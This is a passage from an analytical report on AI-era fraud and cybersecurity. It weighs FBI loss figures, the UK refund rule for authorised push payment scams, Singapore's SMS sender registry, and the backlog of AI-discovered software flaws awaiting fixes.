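| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

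These shares are a poor guide to how much fraud involves AI because they depend on what victims noticed, and someone fooled by a convincing fake voice may never suspect it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap could also exist because most of these fraudsters didn't use AI. Some complaints may also mention AI only because the scammer advertised a fake AI trading program.

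Total reported losses rose 26% from 2024, but the FBI's comparisons with earlier years include no figures for AI, so they can't show whether AI's share of losses grew. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how many of them would have happened without it.

British banks confirmed a record 4.06 million fraud cases in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to Payment Expert (2026), which summarises UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Losses to unauthorised fraud, in which criminals make the payment themselves, usually with stolen card details, fell 5% to £703.4 million. We would expect more cases with smaller losses if attempts had become cheaper, though AI is only one possible reason. Losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into sending the money, rose 19% to £576.4 million.

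Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that firms that handle payments through other companies' apps said fraud was becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally". This evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, defences designed for older scams should still work against many new ones.

### Making banks repay the victim

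In October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks and other payment firms to repay most victims of authorised fraud. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 a claim. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. Many large banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code, but the banks that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

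Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023. It left out the first nine months of 2024, when banks were already preparing for it.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
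| Share of losses that banks repaid | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on international transfers | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million in 2023 | £153 million in 2025 |

After allowing for a regular summer peak, Frontier Economics found that losses on domestic transfers were 21% lower, or £73 million a year. UK Finance reported a 19% rise, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Investment fraud can take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably involved payments from before the rule.

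To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which leaves out the slowest scams. The British evaluation is therefore least informative about investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics looked instead at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits with firms responding to the cost of refunds, because the worst performers had the most to lose. Chance could explain part of the difference, since a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have done better the next year anyway.

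Interviews with the firms support the theory more directly. One firm outside the voluntary code called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The PSR attributes the whole £73 million fall to its policy. Frontier Economics more cautiously calls the rule a key driver and says it can't measure the exact effect.

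Some of the fraud seems to have moved. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, and losses on these almost tripled after several fairly stable years. If the rule caused the entire increase, criminals recovered £39 million of the £73 million, or just over half. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are also exempt, but scams involving them were already growing in 2023, and the domestic total includes many of these scams. The rule doesn't cover transfers between accounts at the same bank either, and the consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in scams using them.

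Preventing fraud and handling claims cost the banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report and subtracted the £39 million in international losses. The result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million, so in purely financial terms the rule may only have broken even. The calculation excludes the distress that victims avoided. It also assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, though Frontier Economics thinks it would probably have grown, partly because of AI.

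### Do refunds make customers careless?

Refunds for fraud raise the same moral hazard question as naloxone, but the evaluation found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and 0.5% because they concluded the customer had invented the scam. Later figures to March 2026 also show 3% of claims rejected for lack of care (PSR, 2026).

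Rejected claims are a weak measure of customer carelessness. Banks told Frontier Economics that they struggle to enforce the standard of care even against customers they consider reckless, and a few suspect that more claims are invented than they can prove.

A better reason to doubt that the rule changed customers' behaviour is that only 24% of consumers knew about it in a January 2025 survey, and customers who don't know about a refund can't become careless because of it. But this also means nobody has yet tested what happens when most customers expect to get their money back. Scams involving small purchases would be a good place to look for carelessness. The number of low-value scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, although some of the increase may come from fraudsters splitting one large payment into several small ones.

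The rule did change the incentives of banks, which can do more than most customers to detect fraud. A bank can see that an account opened last week has received money from 30 strangers, while each stranger sees only a persuasive message. Making banks pay part of the loss gives them a reason to use that information.

### Checking names and delaying payments

Before a transfer, a payee check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. The largest British banking groups began introducing these checks in 2020 and soon covered about 90% of transfers. Most of the benefit therefore probably came before Frontier Economics' data begin, and the evaluation can't separate it from other changes. A payee check should work well against a fake invoice that combines a real supplier's name with a criminal's account number. It should help less against an investment scam, where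 the victim may be sending money to the account they intended.

Delaying a risky transfer gives bank staff time to call the customer and challenge the scammer's story. This matters because stolen money moves quickly, and British banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to repay. Several firms now delay such transfers, but there is no separate estimate of how much fraud this prevents.

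Singapore also lets the police block a person's bank transactions when that person is about to send money to scammers, under a law in force since July 2025. Fintech News Singapore reported that police had issued only two blocking orders by 21 August. In the first half of 2025, by contrast, text messages warned more than 14,200 people whom banks had flagged as possible victims. This reportedly averted S$145 million in losses, or about S$10,000 per person contacted, though that estimate depends on an assumption about how much they would otherwise have sent.

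### Text messages in Singapore

Scammers can make a text message appear to come from a bank by putting the bank's name in the sender field. Since 31 January 2023, Singapore has required organisations that send texts under a name to register it, and phones display messages from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". Scam cases involving text messages fell by 70% in the next three months, according to IMDA, the country's communications regulator.

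The regulator had already announced a 64% fall in text-message scam reports between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, when registration was still voluntary. That comparison probably started from an unusually bad quarter, in which case some of the fall would have happened without a registry. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* puts text messages at 8% of scam reports after the fall. If the total number of reports had stayed constant, text messages would have made up about 22% before it, more than double their 10% average for 2021.

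Singapore also blocked calls from abroad that displayed a local number. Such calls fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million a year later. These are counts of calls, most of which would never have led to a loss.

Figures in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) show that the registry made one route harder to use but didn't stop scams from growing overall.

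| First half of | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 342.1 |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 309.4 |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 |
| 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 |

Scam cases rose by 68% in the year registration became compulsory. They might have risen further without it, but text messages had made up too small a share of scams for the registry to change the total much.

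Some scammers switched channels. Fake messages from Singapore's transport authority became much rarer after registration, but the Singapore Police Force warned in its *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024) that criminals had found other ways to run the same scam. In December 2024, at least 17 people lost at least S$33,000 in total to it. The registry covers ordinary text messages but not Apple's iMessage or Google Messages (Truță, 2025, *Singapore Tells Apple and Google to Block Fake Messages*). The government eventually ordered both companies to block messages that impersonated official senders.

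Scammers were still sending fake courier messages through iMessage in the first half of 2026. But total phishing cases, in which scammers trick people into giving away passwords or card details, fell by 18% from a year earlier, and losses fell from S$30 million to S$9.6 million. Any gains scammers made by moving to iMessage therefore didn't make up for the fall in phishing elsewhere.

Singapore's overall improvement began in 2025, when scam cases fell by 27.6%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. AI models became cheaper and more capable over the same period, so better tools don't inevitably lead to more successful fraud. But it is impossible to say which measure was responsible, because the government had put pressure on online platforms, limited the number of SIM cards per person, restricted services for suspected offenders and introduced caning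 for scammers. Not every type of scam declined, and losses from business email fraud almost tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026.

### More flaws found, and more exploited

Defenders try to find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. AI has made it much faster to find flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

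At a steady share of 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones. Fewer than half as many flaws were found in 2025, so the same share would have meant fewer than 700. Attackers therefore seem to have kept pace with the growing number of discoveries. The figure could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and defenders don't notice every attack.

The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of victims, because an attacker might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Stewart cited a flat count of cyber incidents for the months after June 2026, which suggests that total harm has not doubled along with the number of exploited flaws.

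Many of these flaws had probably been in the software for years before AI found them, and each discovery gives the software's maker a chance to fix one. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume.

Few software makers have as many people to fix flaws as Microsoft does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos, has found flaws much faster than others have repaired them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November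 2026).

The true rate may be higher, because some maintainers may have fixed a flaw before the list recorded it, and others may have received their reports only recently. But if most of the 4,866 flaws were still open in November, the head start of about five months that defenders gained from restricting Mythos ended before they had made full use of it.

Suppose, for example, that the volunteers who maintain a program can check and repair ten flaws a month and usually receive eight reports. If AI raises the number of reports to 20, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. Finding flaws faster would add to the backlog. Maintainers could reduce it with more volunteers, or with AI that writes reliable repairs as well as reports.

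Users then have to install the fix. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days from the day a fix was available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Those figures predate the much larger number of fixes in 2026. The delay is dangerous because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, and AI makes that comparison easier. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the risk for anyone who has not yet installed it.

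### Defences that arrive late or leave people out

Governments usually take years to change the rules, while open-weight models match the leading closed ones within months. The PSR consulted on authorised fraud in 2021, completed its refund rule in December 2023 and enforced it from October 2024. Singapore issued its order to Apple and Google nearly three years after it made sender registration compulsory.

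Slow rulemaking does less damage when a rule covers a result instead of a technique. British banks have to refund a victim whether the scammer used a script from 2015 or a voice-cloning model released last week. Singapore's registry covered only one type of message, so scammers who moved to iMessage avoided it until the government acted again.

Many victims have no institution that must protect or repay them. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 54% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and British banks don't have to refund payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Singapore police describe scammers who bypass payment checks by telling victims to hand over cash, gold or watches in person. In the United States, about 725 complaints about couriers who collected such valuables involved losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. This is riskier than a bank transfer because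 the courier can be arrested, but scammers evidently find it worthwhile when the victim has large savings.

Coverage is also uneven among bank customers. After the British rule took effect, the share of losses that firms repaid ranged from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap. Only about half of victims ask for their money back.

Banks bear most of the cost, although many scams begin on social media or by phone. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees argued that online platforms and telecoms companies should have stronger incentives to prevent them. Singapore's government has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for platforms that break its anti-scam rules. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram accounted for 34.1% of the country's scam cases in the first half of 2026. In Britain, the PSR (2026) planned to start consulting on its own policies in December 2026.

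These defences also need constant renewal, unlike the removal of carbon monoxide from household gas, which suppliers had to do only once. Singapore's police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 52,200 malicious websites in six months, but scammers can register new ones. British banks spend an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detecting and preventing fraud because of the new policies, and they expect to keep spending as scammers change their methods. A refund rule gives them a continuing reason to do so, because each new type of scam it covers costs them money until they learn to stop it.
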